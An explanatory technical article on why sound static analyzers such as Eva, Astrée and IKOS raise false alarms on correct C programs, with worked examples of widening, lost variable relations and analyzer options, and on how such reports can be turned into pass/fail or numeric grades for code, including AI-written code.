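# False alarms from sound static analyzers when they are used to grade code

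## What a sound analyzer reports and how the report becomes a grade

A static analyzer is a program that examines another program's text without running it. Most static analyzers search for suspicious patterns and report only the bugs they happen to find. A smaller group, the sound analyzers, try to prove that a program has no errors of certain kinds. They account for every possible execution, so under their stated assumptions they miss no error of those kinds. Engineers use them on flight-control software and reactor controls written in C. They can also be used to grade code, including code written by AI models, and a proof covers inputs that no test suite tries. But sound analyzers also report problems in programs that have none, and a grader that counts these false alarms as errors fails code that should have passed.

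### Run-time errors and alarms

A run-time error is an operation that crashes the program or whose result the C language leaves undefined. Examples include division by zero, reading or writing outside an array, and signed overflow, where a result is too large for its integer type. A run-time error need not stop the program. *RTE Runtime Error Annotation Generation* (Herrmann, Signoles and Blanchard, 2026) gives the example of adding 1 to the largest signed 32-bit integer, 2147483647. On most machines the result wraps round to the most negative number, but the C standard allows the compiler to produce code that does anything. Writing past the end of an array can also overwrite a neighbouring variable and leave the program running on wrong data.

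A short loop from Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues (2026), in *The Eva plug-in*, shows such an error:

```c
int i, t[10];
for (i = 0; i <= 8+2; i++)
    t[i] = i;
```

The array `t` has ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. On the eleventh pass `i` equals 10, and the loop writes to `t[10]`, which does not exist. The analyzer Eva reports an out-of-bounds access at that line and gives the condition that would make it safe, `i < 10`. Such a report is called an alarm. It means that the analyzer could not prove an operation free of run-time errors, and this one is true because the loop does write outside the array.

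Alarms can also be false, and a false alarm may look just like a true one in the log. The tutorial by Bühler and colleagues analyzes the reference code of Skein, a hash function (a function that condenses a message into a short number). An early run produces several alarms about array cells that the code might read before giving them a value. One of them concerns an array that a four-pass loop fills completely. This alarm was false because Eva had merged the passes into one approximate description that didn't record which cells the loop had filled. At a more precise setting, only one alarm remains, with the same wording as before, and it is true. The tutorial's test program requests a hash of 8 bits instead of 8 bytes, so seven of the eight bytes it prints are leftover memory, although all eight had looked plausible when the program was compiled and run normally.

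A false alarm is an alarm on an operation that cannot fail in any execution allowed by the chosen starting conditions. For example, if a function computes `100 / x`, an alarm on the division is false only if callers may not pass zero, so someone has to decide whether they may. The ground truth is the independently established answer to whether an operation, or a whole program, can fail.

### Why no tool avoids them altogether

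No tool can, for every program, catch all errors, finish running, and avoid false alarms. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

No analyzer can detect division by zero perfectly, because a perfect detector could be used to determine whether any program stops, and Turing showed that nothing can determine this in every case. A programmer could take any program that contains no division (repeated subtraction can always replace it) and add a last line that divides 5 by 0. The extended program divides by zero exactly when the original reaches its end, so the detector's answer would show whether the original stops. The same construction works with an out-of-bounds access or any other run-time error on the last line.

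Designers of static analyzers have to accept either missed errors or false alarms. Ordinary bug finders give up soundness and miss errors. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that Astrée, a sound analyzer for embedded software, signals all possible errors and occasionally signals one that cannot happen. Eva makes the same choice as Astrée. Its analysis always ends, even on a program that loops forever, because Eva approximates the effect of any loop it does not follow step by step.

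A tool could in principle try every case, because a real computer has finite memory, but this can take far too long. Bühler and colleagues calculate that a function with two 32-bit inputs would take 600 years to test exhaustively, even if each run took a billionth of a second.

However, the impossibility applies to all programs taken together, so a false alarm is not inevitable for any particular program. École Normale Supérieure reports that in November 2003 Astrée proved the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, free of run-time errors with no false alarms. One has to measure how many false alarms a tool raises on a given kind of code.

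### Four tools and their verdicts

Eva, short for Evolved Value Analysis, is part of Frama-C, an open-source platform for analyzing C programs from the French research institute CEA-List. For each variable at each point of the program, Eva computes a set that contains every value the variable can take there, and possibly others. It raises an alarm on a division whenever the set for the divisor contains zero. This technique of running a program on descriptions of sets of values, instead of on single values, is called abstract interpretation, and Astrée and IKOS also use it. When Eva evaluates a property such as `i < 10`, the result is valid, unknown or invalid. Bühler and colleagues caution that an invalid result is not necessarily a proven bug, since an earlier approximation may have led the analysis down a path that no real execution takes. Even a property that is invalid every time Eva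 evaluates it may be in code that never runs.

RTE, a companion plug-in in Frama-C, does much less: it writes the checks down as assertions. Before an access to `t[i]` in a ten-cell array, it inserts `0 <= i` and `i < 10`, whether or not the surrounding code keeps `i` in range. It leaves out assertions that are trivially true and marks a few as invalid, but it performs no advanced analysis of values. The number of RTE assertions therefore measures how many risky operations a program contains and is not evidence that any of them fails. Another plug-in has to prove the assertions, often WP, which turns them into logical formulas. *CASP* (2025), which presents a dataset of C code for verification, describes how these formulas are sent to automatic provers with a time limit. A formula still unproved when the time runs out is equivalent to an alarm.

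Astrée began in November 2001 at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and has been a commercial AbsInt product since December 2009. It analyzes C and, since 2020, C++. AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis* lists Airbus, Bosch and the reactor builder Framatome among its users. The academic project targeted embedded programs without recursion or dynamic memory allocation (requesting memory while the program runs). Everyday C programs often use both, so Astrée's record on flight software may not carry over to them. Its main output is a list of alarms, each a potential run-time error. According to AbsInt, if Astrée can prove that an alarm always occurs in a specific context, it classifies the alarm as a definite run-time error. An empty list means that Astrée has proved the absence of errors.

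IKOS, an analyzer for C and C++ from NASA's Ames Research Center, works on the output of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, because analyzers that read source code can reject programs that compilers accept. Brat, Navas and colleagues report in *IKOS* that all three commercial analyzers they had licences for rejected the source code of Paparazzi, a drone autopilot, although the compiler GCC accepted it. According to the README of IKOS 3.5, as distributed by the Linux project Debian, the analyzer gives each check one of four verdicts: safe, error, unreachable or warning. A warning can be a real bug or a false alarm, because it can mean that the statement fails in some executions, that the analyzer lacked information (about an outside input, say), or that it was not powerful enough to find a proof.

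| Tool | Proved safe | Left open | Strongest negative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | no alarm, or "valid" for a written property | "unknown" | "invalid" |
| IKOS | "safe" | "warning" | "error" |
| Astrée | no alarm | alarm | "definite runtime error" |
| RTE with WP | assertion proved | assertion not proved | some assertions marked invalid by RTE |

### Turning a report into a grade

A grader has to reduce these verdicts to a pass/fail result or a number. The IKOS README includes a sample report for a program that fills a ten-cell array correctly, then writes one cell past the end and reads that cell back. IKOS performs seven checks and finds five safe, two in error and none in doubt.

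The strictest rule passes a program only if it is clean, meaning that the analyzer raises no alarm on it. The sample program fails under this rule. *AutoICE* (2025), which presents a method for generating verifiable C code with language models, applies the same standard to proofs with WP, counting code as verified only when every goal is proved. The rule is easy to interpret, but a single false alarm fails a program no matter how many proofs succeed.

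A grader can instead count alarms, which gives the sample program a score of two, where lower is better. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) turns counts into three grades for code that a model has tried to repair. Code passes if it has no remaining findings, gets a partial grade if it has fewer than the average for the model's code before repair, and fails otherwise. The counts come from CodeQL and Bandit, which are not sound, so code that passes may still have problems they missed. Counts or similar scores can also be used in training. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) includes a static checker among the sources of reward it compares, because a checker can give graded feedback without running the code.

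A file the analyzer cannot process yields no alarms. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026) ran Eva on 355 C files. The analysis succeeded on 145 of them, with an average of 0.29 alarms per file and never more than three. The other 210 analyses failed, but the results table lists them with zero alarms, which lowers the average over all files to 0.12. A grader that looked only at the count would give all 210 files a perfect score, so a grader must first check that the analysis finished.

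The remaining option is the share of checks proved safe, which is five out of seven, or 71%, for the sample program. Brat and colleagues report a related figure for IKOS on flight-control software. The analyzer settled 91% to 99% of array-bounds checks with certainty across four programs. That figure rates the analyzer and would make a poor grade for the program, because it counts definite errors as well as safe checks. A grade should credit only the safe checks, since the sample program would otherwise score 100% even though two of its seven operations definitely fail.

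A grade based on the percentage of checks that raise no alarm also depends on the size of the program. A program with ten alarms among 1,000 checks gets 99%, while one with a single alarm among ten checks gets 90%, so the program with more unresolved alarms gets the better grade.

A grader could also misread the percentage in Eva's closing summary. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, Eva raises 143 alarms and reports that 100% of the logical properties reached have been proven. That percentage covers assertions and the preconditions of called functions, but not the alarms. The program had eleven such properties, all valid. To compute the share of run-time checks proved, a grader needs a count of all the checks. RTE can give a rough count, but it does not cover exactly the same errors as Eva.

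### What a pass proves and a fail does not

Whichever rule a grader adopts, a clean report from a completed analysis proves that no execution within the starting conditions commits an error of the kinds checked. An alarm leaves open whether such an error can occur. Even a stronger verdict may leave this open, because an IKOS "error" can mark a statement that the program never reaches.

The proof holds only under its assumptions. After correcting its test, the Skein tutorial obtains a clean report that covers the hashing of one particular message. It then replaces the message with 80 arbitrary bytes, and the next clean report covers every message of that length, provided the program calls the library's three functions in the same order. If the analysis is set up badly, a clean report can guarantee almost nothing. Bühler and colleagues describe a function whose body runs only if an earlier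 function has set a flag. If someone starts the analysis at the later function, as though it were the start of a complete program, Eva treats the flag as zero, ignores the code that depends on it, and misses any error there. A program can also be free of run-time errors and still be incorrect, as when a sorting function returns its input unsorted.

Within those limits, a pass is reliable. The programs that fail include both faulty ones and error-free ones that drew false alarms, and the report alone is often not enough to distinguish them. The false-fail rate is the share of error-free programs that fail because of false alarms. Measuring it requires ground truth from outside the report.

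## How a correct program comes to raise an alarm

A false alarm arises when the analyzer's description of a program's values includes an impossible case in which an operation would fail.

### From descriptions to alarms

A state of a program is the value of every variable at one moment. Let R be the set of states in which real executions can reach a given line. The analyzer does not compute R itself. It computes a description A, such as "x is between 0 and 10", and γ(A) stands for all the states that fit the description. Soundness is the condition

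R ⊆ γ(A)

or, in words, every state that can really occur fits the description. To guarantee this, the analyzer must handle each kind of statement correctly. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2007), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, explain the design of Astrée, which they first presented in 2003. In simplified notation, their requirement for a statement S is

S(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(S♯(A))

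The analyzer's version of a statement S, written S♯, turns one description into another. Given a description A, the new description must cover every result of running S on a state that fits A. If this holds for every statement, and the first description covers every starting state, then R ⊆ γ(A) holds at every line.

Now let F be the set of states in which the operation on a line fails. For a division by `x`, F contains every state with `x` equal to zero. The analyzer raises an alarm when

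γ(A) ∩ F ≠ ∅

If there is no alarm, no state that fits the description can fail. Every real state fits the description, so the operation is safe. An alarm is true if any of the failing states belong to R, and false if they all lie in γ(A) but outside R. Arthaud expresses the same idea in *Static Analysis using Abstract Interpretation*, a set of slides on IKOS, as semantics(P) ⊆ abstraction(P) ⊆ specification(P). A correct program's behaviour always lies within the specification, but the proof succeeds only if the larger abstraction does too.

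Extra states cause a false alarm only if one of them fails a check. Suppose `x` can only be 1 or 3, and the analyzer records its range as 1 to 3. Dividing by `x` raises no alarm, but dividing by `x - 2` does, because the range includes 2.

### Assignments, tests and merges

An analyzer's abstract domain is the kind of description it uses. The simplest domain is the interval, which consists of a lower and an upper bound. IKOS uses intervals for integers by default. Eva is more exact for small sets. By default it lists up to eight integers individually. For larger sets it keeps an interval, with a step if there is one, as in "the even numbers from 0 to 256". In an example from Bühler and colleagues, a function returns one of twelve numbers from a table, and Eva reports only that the result lies between 2 and 31.

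For an assignment, the analyzer evaluates the right-hand side on descriptions. If `x` is between 0 and 10, then `y = x + 1` puts `y` between 1 and 11, which is exact. Precision suffers when a variable occurs twice in an expression, because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent. Bühler and colleagues give this example, in which `t` has 101 cells:

```c
x = Frama_C_interval(-10, 10);  /* any integer from -10 to 10 */
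i = x * x;
y = t[i];
```

A square is never negative, so the read is safe. But Eva multiplies the interval for `x`, -10 to 10, by itself. The result includes -10 times 10, so Eva puts `i` between -100 and 100 and raises a false alarm about a negative index. Eva can instead evaluate the square separately for negative and positive `x`, which gives 0 to 100 but slows the analysis slightly. Astrée simplifies expressions before evaluating them. For `x` between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts `x - 0.2*x` between -0.2 and 1, but simplifying the expression to `0.8*x` gives a range of 0 to 0.8.

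At a test, the analyzer narrows the description for each branch. If `x` is between 0 and 10, then `if (x < 5)` leaves 0 to 4 in one branch and 5 to 10 in the other. This works only if the domain can express the narrower set. Bühler and colleagues show a function whose argument `d` may be any integer except zero. Eva still describes `d` as any integer, because it has no way to represent an interval with a hole in the middle. By the same reasoning, the usual protection against division by zero can fail to prevent an alarm:

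```c
if (d != 0)
    r = 100 / d;
```

The problem disappears if `d` cannot be negative, because the test then leaves an interval that starts at 1. It also disappears if the analyzer treats negative and positive `d` as separate cases.

After two branches, the analyzer merges their descriptions into one that covers both. If `x` is 2 after one branch and 7 after the other, an interval analyzer continues with "2 to 7". Eva keeps the two exact values, but either way, the merged description omits which value of `x` went with which values of the other variables.

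### Loops and widening

For a loop, the analyzer needs one description that holds at the start of every pass. It takes the description from before the loop, applies the loop body, merges the result with what it had, and repeats until the description stops changing. That final description is called a fixpoint. This process could take as many passes as the loop itself, or never end, so analyzers use widening, which enlarges any bound that is still growing.

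Plain widening moves a growing bound straight to infinity. When an upper bound grows from b to b′, Astrée instead raises it to the smallest value on a fixed list of thresholds that is at least b′. The list is finite and ends in infinity, so the bound can grow only a limited number of times.

Bühler and colleagues illustrate the loss of precision with a loop equivalent to this one, where the function `c` is unknown:

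```c
int y = 0, i = 0;
do {
    i = i + 1;
    if (c(i))
        y = 2*i;
} while (i < 100);
```

After the loop, `y` is really an even number from 0 to 200, but Eva infers an even number from 0 to 256. To see how this can happen, assume that the thresholds are 4, 16, 64 and 256, and that `i` has an additional threshold at 99 because that is the largest value at which the loop can repeat. The table gives the ranges of `i` and `y`, and every value of `y` is even.

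| Pass | At the start of the body | When the loop is about to repeat | After merging and widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `i` = 0, `y` = 0 | `i` = 1, `y` 0 to 2 | `i` 0 to 4, `y` 0 to 4 |
| 2 | `i` 0 to 4, `y` 0 to 4 | `i` 1 to 5, `y` 0 to 10 | `i` 0 to 16, `y` 0 to 16 |
| 3 | `i` 0 to 16, `y` 0 to 16 | `i` 1 to 17, `y` 0 to 34 | `i` 0 to 64, `y` 0 to 64 |
| 4 | `i` 0 to 64, `y` 0 to 64 | `i` 1 to 65, `y` 0 to 130 | `i` 0 to 99, `y` 0 to 256 |
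| 5 | `i` 0 to 99, `y` 0 to 256 | `i` 1 to 99, `y` 0 to 256 | no change |

With widening, the analysis takes five passes instead of a hundred. In the fourth, the upper bound of `y` reaches 130, and widening raises it to 256. In the fifth, the assignment `y = 2*i` can produce at most 200, but if `c(i)` is false, `y` keeps its old value, which according to the description may be as high as 256.

Some analyzers follow widening with narrowing, further passes that try to tighten the result. Narrowing would not help here, because each extra pass would carry the old range of `y` through the branch where `c(i)` is false, and 256 would remain in the range.

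Now suppose the program uses `y` to read from a table with 201 cells:

```c
int table[201];
/* the loop above */
r = table[y];
```

The cells are numbered 0 to 200, so the read is always safe. But the analyzer's description also contains the 28 even numbers from 202 to 256, none of which is a valid index. The analyzer therefore raises an alarm with the condition `y < 201`, and this correct program fails under the strictest grading rule. If the table had 257 cells, the analyzer would raise no alarm with the same description.

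The analyzer can avoid this alarm by following all hundred passes separately, which gives the exact result but takes more computation. Someone can also remove the alarm by supplying 200 as a threshold for `y`. The bound then moves from 130 to 200 in the fourth pass, and the fifth pass confirms it.

Widening can also affect variables that have little to do with the loop. *Widen hints for a variable should not influence the values for other variables* (yakobowski, 2011) reported that Eva's predecessor gave a variable the range 30 to 127 instead of exactly 30 after someone added a threshold for a different variable. The developers have since fixed this. Frama-C's *[Eva] Improves widenings on nested loops* describes a similar effect with nested loops. Widening in the inner loop could also enlarge the range of the outer loop's counter, which led to an overflow alarm when the program incremented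 that counter. Eva now postpones the inner widening to avoid this.

### Lost relations between variables

Even when every variable has an exact description, the analyzer can lose the connection between them. Bühler and colleagues use this example:

```c
x = c ? 0 : 1;
y = x ? 0 : 1;
z = 10 / (x - y);
```

One of `x` and `y` is always 0 and the other is always 1, so the divisor is either -1 or 1. After merging the branches, the analyzer records only that each variable is 0 or 1. That allows `x` and `y` to be equal, which would make the divisor 0, so the analyzer raises an alarm at the division.

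Relational domains store facts about several variables at once. Octagons, for instance, store lower and upper bounds on the sum and the difference of two variables. They don't remove the alarm in this example. An octagon can express that `x + y` equals 1, but its bounds on `x - y` are -1 and 1, and that range contains 0. The alarm disappears if the analyzer keeps the two branches apart until after the division, which is called trace partitioning. The value of `x - y` is then -1 in one branch and 1 in the other. In the manual, Eva raises no alarm on this division because it kept the states separate.

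Octagons do help when the check depends on a range of differences:

```c
k = Frama_C_interval(0, 10);
x = y - k;
r = t[y - x];   /* t has 11 cells */
```

If `y` is between 0 and 1000, intervals put `y - x` anywhere from -1000 to 1010. An octagon records that `y - x` is between 0 and 10, which proves the read safe. Polyhedra can express any linear inequality but need exponential time. The time octagons need grows with the cube of the number of variables, so Astrée applies them to small groups of variables. For a program of 75,000 lines after preprocessing, Blanchet and colleagues report 2,600 groups averaging four variables each, of which only 400 improved the result. Eva's octagons relate only variables that occur in the same instruction, and by default the relations do not carry over into or out of a function call.

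Loops that advance a pointer alongside a counter lose a different relation:

```c
int t[100];
int *p = t;
for (int i = 0; i < 100; i++)
    *p++ = i;
```

The loop test limits `i` but not `p`, so widening can extend the analyzer's range for `p` past the end of the array. The gauge domain relates each variable to the number of completed passes through the loop. It establishes that `p` has moved exactly `i` cells, so every write is in bounds. Gauges are efficient, but in Eva they cover only local variables that change by a constant amount in each pass and are not part of an array or structure. They also work less well for unsigned variables, which may wrap around.

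A test can also lose its effect because the program stores the tested value indirectly:

```c
if (u[i] < 8)
    t[u[i]] = 2;   /* t has 10 cells, u holds unsigned values */
```

Eva's main domain has no separate description for the cell of `u` at the unknown index `i`, so the test does not narrow any range and Eva raises a false alarm at the write. Another domain, symbolic locations, stores a range for the expression `u[i]` itself. Bühler and colleagues call it useful on most analyses and very efficient.

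Flags can also cause false alarms. If a program sets `ok = (n > 0)` and later divides by `n` inside `if (ok)`, the analyzer has to track that `n` is positive whenever `ok` is true, or it will report a possible division by zero. Astrée does this with decision trees that store a separate range for the number under each combination of flag values. The number of combinations doubles with every flag. When Blanchet and colleagues let a single tree include as many as 36 flags, performance was very bad, but a limit of three made the analysis efficient and precise.

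### Merged branches

Merging can introduce a dangerous value even when only one variable matters. In the following code `x` is between -50 and 50:

```c
if (x >= 0) d = x + 1;
else        d = x;
r = 100 / d;
```

The first branch gives `d` a value from 1 to 51, and the second a value from -50 to -1. `d` is never zero, but the merged interval from -50 to 51 contains zero. Trace partitioning removes this alarm too, because the analyzer checks the division once for each branch.

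Delaying the merge means that the analyzer must analyze the code after the branches several times. In Eva, each additional branching point of delay can in theory double the analysis time, although Bühler and colleagues find that a delay of one branching point is enough in most cases. Astrée applies the technique only in a few functions that the user selects, and merges the cases when the function returns.

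An analyzer can also split on the value of a variable. Bühler and colleagues take a table of twelve numbers in increasing order, from 0 to 89, and subtract each entry from the next. The result is never negative, but Eva cannot prove this because it computes the ranges of the two entries independently. It can prove it if it analyzes each of the eleven possible indices separately. By default, Eva cancels such a split when there are more than 100 values.

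### Array cells described together

A program often fills an array in a loop and relies on the contents afterwards:

```c
int t[5][10];   /* global, so every cell starts at 0 */
for (int row = 0; row < 5; row++)
    for (int col = 0; col < 10; col++)
        t[row][col] = 1;
r = 100 / t[4][9];
```

When the analyzer merges the passes, it no longer has an exact index for each write. Any cell might have received the 1 or kept its old 0, so its description must include both, and the analyzer raises an alarm at the division. Bühler and colleagues show that, with a limited allowance for separate passes, Eva computes exactly 1 for the first 26 cells of this array and "0 or 1" for the other 24. With a larger allowance, it computes 1 for every cell.

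Following each pass of the loop separately is practical for small arrays of known size. For large arrays, Eva has an experimental domain that divides the array into segments, such as the cells before index `i`, the cell at `i`, and the cells after it. Eva can then establish that the loop has filled every cell before `i` without examining each one. The domain works on most simple loops but may fail on less common patterns.

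Astrée represents some large arrays with a single description for all their cells. This saves computation and is sufficient if only the overall range of the data matters, but it causes alarms when a program depends on particular entries. IKOS can also raise false alarms on lookup tables. Arthaud lists one from the drone software AeroQuad, where the program takes a pin number from a six-entry table and uses it as an index into another array.

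### Allocated memory and linked lists

Memory from `malloc` has no name in the source code, unlike a declared variable, and a loop can request any number of blocks. An analyzer that created a new description for each block might never finish. By default, Eva therefore uses the same description for blocks that come from the same `malloc` call, reached through the same chain of function calls.

```c
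for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    p[i] = malloc(sizeof(int));
    if (!p[i]) return -1;
    *p[i] = 1;
}
```

The assignment writes to one block, but the description stands for all of them, so it must allow for some block still being uninitialized. A later read of `*p[0]` can therefore trigger an alarm even though the loop has written to that block. Eva can give every allocation its own description, which is precise, but the analysis may never finish. It can also give separate descriptions to a fixed number of allocations and share descriptions after that, which keeps the analysis precise for loops with a small known bound.

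Linked lists make this worse, because the links between nodes are themselves part of the shared description. This is the standard way to release a list:

```c
while (head) {
    next = head->next;
    free(head);
    head = next;
}
```

If the list has no cycle, the code never touches a node after freeing it. But if the analyzer uses one description for all nodes, it must assume that a node's `next` pointer may lead to any node, including the one the program just freed. It must then allow for a use of freed memory in the next pass. Bühler and colleagues warn that imprecision accumulates quickly with dynamic allocation and that linked lists often give poor results.

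None of the numerical domains solves this problem, because the missing fact is about the shape of the list, not the range of a number. Shape analysis, a separate family of techniques, can describe a list as a chain of distinct nodes, but it takes a lot of computation, and Eva's domains do not include it. The analyzer can still follow each node separately if the list is short and its length is known.

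### Casts and floating-point rounding

C lets a program treat an address as an integer, and allocators often use this to round an address up to a multiple of eight:

```c
char buf[64];
char *p = (char *)(((uintptr_t)buf + 7) & ~(uintptr_t)7);
*p = 0;
```

The result is at most seven bytes into `buf`, so the write is safe. Eva represents an address as a variable and an offset from its start. It can add 7 to the offset, but clearing the last three bits requires the numerical address, which Eva does not have. When Eva cannot represent the result of such arithmetic, it uses an unknown value derived from the address of `buf`, and a write through that value is likely to cause an alarm. An experimental domain that tracks individual bits can sometimes recover the information.

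Casts between integer types can also cause alarms. Arthaud reports false alarms in AeroQuad on a loop that sets three array cells to zero. The loop counter is a single byte, so each increment converts it to a larger integer and back.

Floating-point arithmetic adds rounding errors, and a sound analyzer must allow for them both in the program and in its own calculations. For example, if a loop starts with `x` at 0 and repeats `x = 0.9*x + 1`, `x` approaches 10 and never exceeds it. In exact arithmetic the range 0 to 10 is stable, because 0.9 times 10 plus 1 is 10. An analyzer that rounds its bounds outward to be safe gets a number slightly above 10, treats the range as still growing, and raises the upper bound to the next threshold. If that threshold is 100 and the program uses `x` as an index into an array of eleven cells, the analyzer raises a false alarm. Astrée avoids this by adding a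 small margin to the range before it tests for stability, which makes the result slightly less exact.

Digital filters, which smooth a signal with the help of earlier outputs, need a domain of their own. This one receives an input `t` between -1 and 1 in each pass:

```c
next = 1.5*x - 0.64*y + t;
y = x;
x = next;
```

If `x` and `y` both lie between -M and M, intervals allow `next` to reach 2.14M + 1. No finite M is stable, so widening ends at infinity and the analyzer reports a possible overflow. Blanchet and colleagues show that a constraint of the form x² - axy + by² ≤ k continues to hold after every pass if 0 < b < 1, a² < 4b and k is at least (T/(1 - √b))², where T is the largest size of the input. With a = 1.5, b = 0.64 and T = 1, k is 25. If the filter starts at zero, `x` then stays between about -14.4 and 14.4, before a small allowance for rounding. Astrée's ellipsoid domain searches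 for constraints of this kind, which describe ellipses. The domain does not help with code that lacks the form of such a filter.

| Domain | Example of a fact it can express | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | `x` is between 0 and 100 | no connection between variables |
| Equalities | `y` equals `x + 1` | needs an equality in the code |
| Symbolic locations | `u[i]` is below 8 | not passed on to called functions |
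| Gauges | `y` equals `2*i + 5` in pass `i` | constant change per pass |
| Octagons | `y - x` is between 0 and 10 | two variables at a time |
| Polyhedra | `x + 2*y` is at most `z` | exponential cost |
| Decision trees | `n` is positive whenever `ok` is set | few flags at a time |
| Array segments | all cells before `i` contain 1 | simple loops only |
| Ellipsoids | x² - 1.5xy + 0.64y² is at most 25 | digital filters only |

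### Which causes matter in ordinary C

Blanchet and colleagues adapted Astrée to one kind of program. They started from an earlier version that raised 1,200 false alarms on 132,000 lines of control software, then added abstract domains and refined existing ones until 11 false alarms remained. One refinement typically removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms, because a single cause often led to many alarms further on in the program. But the software was mostly generated by a tool, used no dynamic memory allocation, and used pointers only to pass variables to functions.

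General-purpose C has a different mix of constructs. Digital filters are rare, and rounding matters mainly where a program feeds floating-point results back into a loop. Address arithmetic is common in allocators and low-level libraries but unusual elsewhere. Lost relations, merged branches and arrays filled in loops can occur in almost any program, including short exercises, and the techniques above can remove many of the resulting alarms. Programs that build lists or trees of unknown size are also routine, but their alarms are harder to remove because greater numerical precision does not show which nodes are distinct.

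## What is counted as an error, and how alarms are counted

A correct program can fail for reasons other than approximation. Before the analysis, someone has to decide which operations count as errors and what values the program may start with, and afterwards how to turn the log into a number. Any of these decisions can change the grade of the same program.

### Counting risky operations

RTE generates its assertions from the program text alone. For `z = y / x`, where all three variables have type `int`, it generates one assertion that `x` is nonzero and another that the quotient is at most 2147483647. The second fails only when dividing -2147483648 by -1. A left shift `x << y` gets three assertions, which require the shift distance to be between 0 and 31, `x` to be nonnegative, and the result to fit in an `int`.

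In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, `cx`, `cy` and `cz` are signed bytes, which hold values from -128 to 127:

```c
cz = cx + cy;
```

C converts both bytes to `int` before adding them, so the sum always lies between -256 and 254. RTE still generates two assertions that the sum fits into a 32-bit `int`, neither of which can fail. By default, it generates none for the conversion of the sum back to a byte, which is the step that can change the value.

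The number of assertions depends on how the code is written, including details unrelated to safety. For a read of `t[i]` from a known array, RTE generates two assertions if `i` is signed and one if it is unsigned. If someone prints the annotated program and runs RTE on the printed file, RTE adds every assertion again.

Two of RTE's defaults also make its count a poor denominator for the share of checks that Eva has proved. RTE skips every function that Eva has already analyzed, so running Eva first can reduce the count to zero. RTE also writes no assertions about uninitialized variables unless the user asks for them, but Eva always checks for these variables. In the sample summary with 143 alarms, 64 were about uninitialized variables, and RTE's default count would have included no matching assertions.

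Eva, by contrast, leaves out every condition it can prove. It raises no alarm on the sum of two bytes, and its alarm on the loop that writes past the end of `t` omits `0 <= i`. If Eva had no information about `i`, a single array access could produce two alarms. Even Eva's total is a count of unproved conditions, several of which can belong to one line.

### Which events count as errors

Some of Eva's options affect only how precisely it analyzes a program. Others, the correctness options, change what it assumes or what it counts as an error. Here is one line whose grade depends on them:

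```c
hash = hash * 33 + c;
```

Suppose `hash` is an unsigned 32-bit integer that starts at 5381, and `c` is the next character of a string. By the fourth character, the exact value of the hash exceeds 4,294,967,295, the largest the type can hold, so the stored value wraps round. The C standard defines this behaviour, and many hash functions rely on it. Eva raises no alarm by default, but it does with the option `-warn-unsigned-overflow`, and the program then fails under the strictest grading rule. If the programmer declares `hash` as a signed `int`, Eva raises an alarm by default, and the option `-no-warn-signed-overflow` removes it.

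The overflow in the unsigned version really happens, so the alarm on it is not false. Such an alarm is better called disputed, because people can disagree only about whether the overflow is an error. A more precise analysis may remove false alarms but not disputed ones like this.

The table lists the main defaults in Eva 33.0, released in July 2026. NaN ("not a number") is the result of floating-point operations such as 0.0/0.0.

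| Event | Default | Option that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed overflow | alarm | `-no-warn-signed-overflow` |
| Unsigned overflow | no alarm | `-warn-unsigned-overflow` |
| Conversion to an integer type too small for the value | no alarm | `-warn-signed-downcast`, `-warn-unsigned-downcast` |
| Pointer moved outside its array | no alarm until the program uses the pointer | `-warn-invalid-pointer` |
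| Misaligned pointer | alarm | `-no-warn-unaligned-pointer` |
| Infinite or NaN result | alarm | `-warn-special-float none` |
| Left shift of a negative number | alarm | `-no-warn-left-shift-negative` |
| Right shift of a negative number | no alarm | `-warn-right-shift-negative` |
| Unreliable pointer comparison, such as `&a < &b` | alarm | `-eva-warn-undefined-pointer-comparison none` |
| Use of memory from `malloc` without a check for failure | alarm | `-eva-no-alloc-returns-null` |

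Tools also differ in what they count as an error. Eva raises an alarm on a function that returns the sum of two arbitrary floating-point numbers, because the sum may be infinite. IKOS ignores floating-point variables and checks only integer divisions for zero, so it raises no alarm on `1.0 / x`. Like Eva, IKOS leaves its check for unsigned overflow off. According to the README distributed by Debian, this is because the C standard does not class such overflow as undefined behaviour.

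Sometimes the policy depends on how the programmer writes an access. In an array declared as `int t[10][10]`, the expression `t[0][12]` refers to the same memory as `t[1][2]`. Eva raises an alarm on `t[0][12]`, on the assumption that the programmer meant to stay within row 0. It raises none if the program stores the address `&t[0][12]` in a pointer and reads through the pointer. The option `-unsafe-arrays` makes Eva accept both.

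Switching off a check may only move the alarm. In this example `n` is any `int` from 0 upwards:

```c
i = n + 1;
r = t[i % 10];   /* t has 10 cells */
```

By default, Eva raises an alarm at the addition, then continues with only the results that did not overflow. In those, `i` is at least 1 and the read is safe. With `-no-warn-signed-overflow`, Eva treats the result as wrapping around, so `i` may be -2147483648. The remainder is then -8, and Eva raises the alarm at the read. It still prints a reminder at the addition, so a grader that counts every line containing the word "Warning" would count two problems instead of one.

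Frama-C's experimental `-audit-prepare` feature records the correctness options, the active warning categories and a checksum of every source file. `-audit-check` then reports any difference in a later run. A grader could use the two together to confirm that a repeated analysis applied the same policy to the same code.

### What the program may start with

By default, Eva treats the function where the analysis starts as the beginning of a complete program. Global variables have their initial values, or zero if the program gives none. Each argument of the function can have any value of its type. For a pointer argument, Eva creates an array of two cells and treats the pointer as either null or the array's address. Parts of the array may also be invalid memory.

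These assumptions can fail a function that works for all its callers:

```c
int last(const int *v, int n) {
    return v[n - 1];
}

int main(void) {
    int a[5] = {3, 1, 4, 1, 5};
    return last(a, 5);
}
```

If the analysis starts at `main`, `n` is 5 and `v` points to five cells, so Eva raises no alarm. If it starts at `last`, Eva raises two alarms. The subtraction overflows when `n` is -2147483648, and the read may go through a null pointer or beyond the second cell. Both alarms are true for Eva's starting state, but false if callers must pass a non-empty array and its length.

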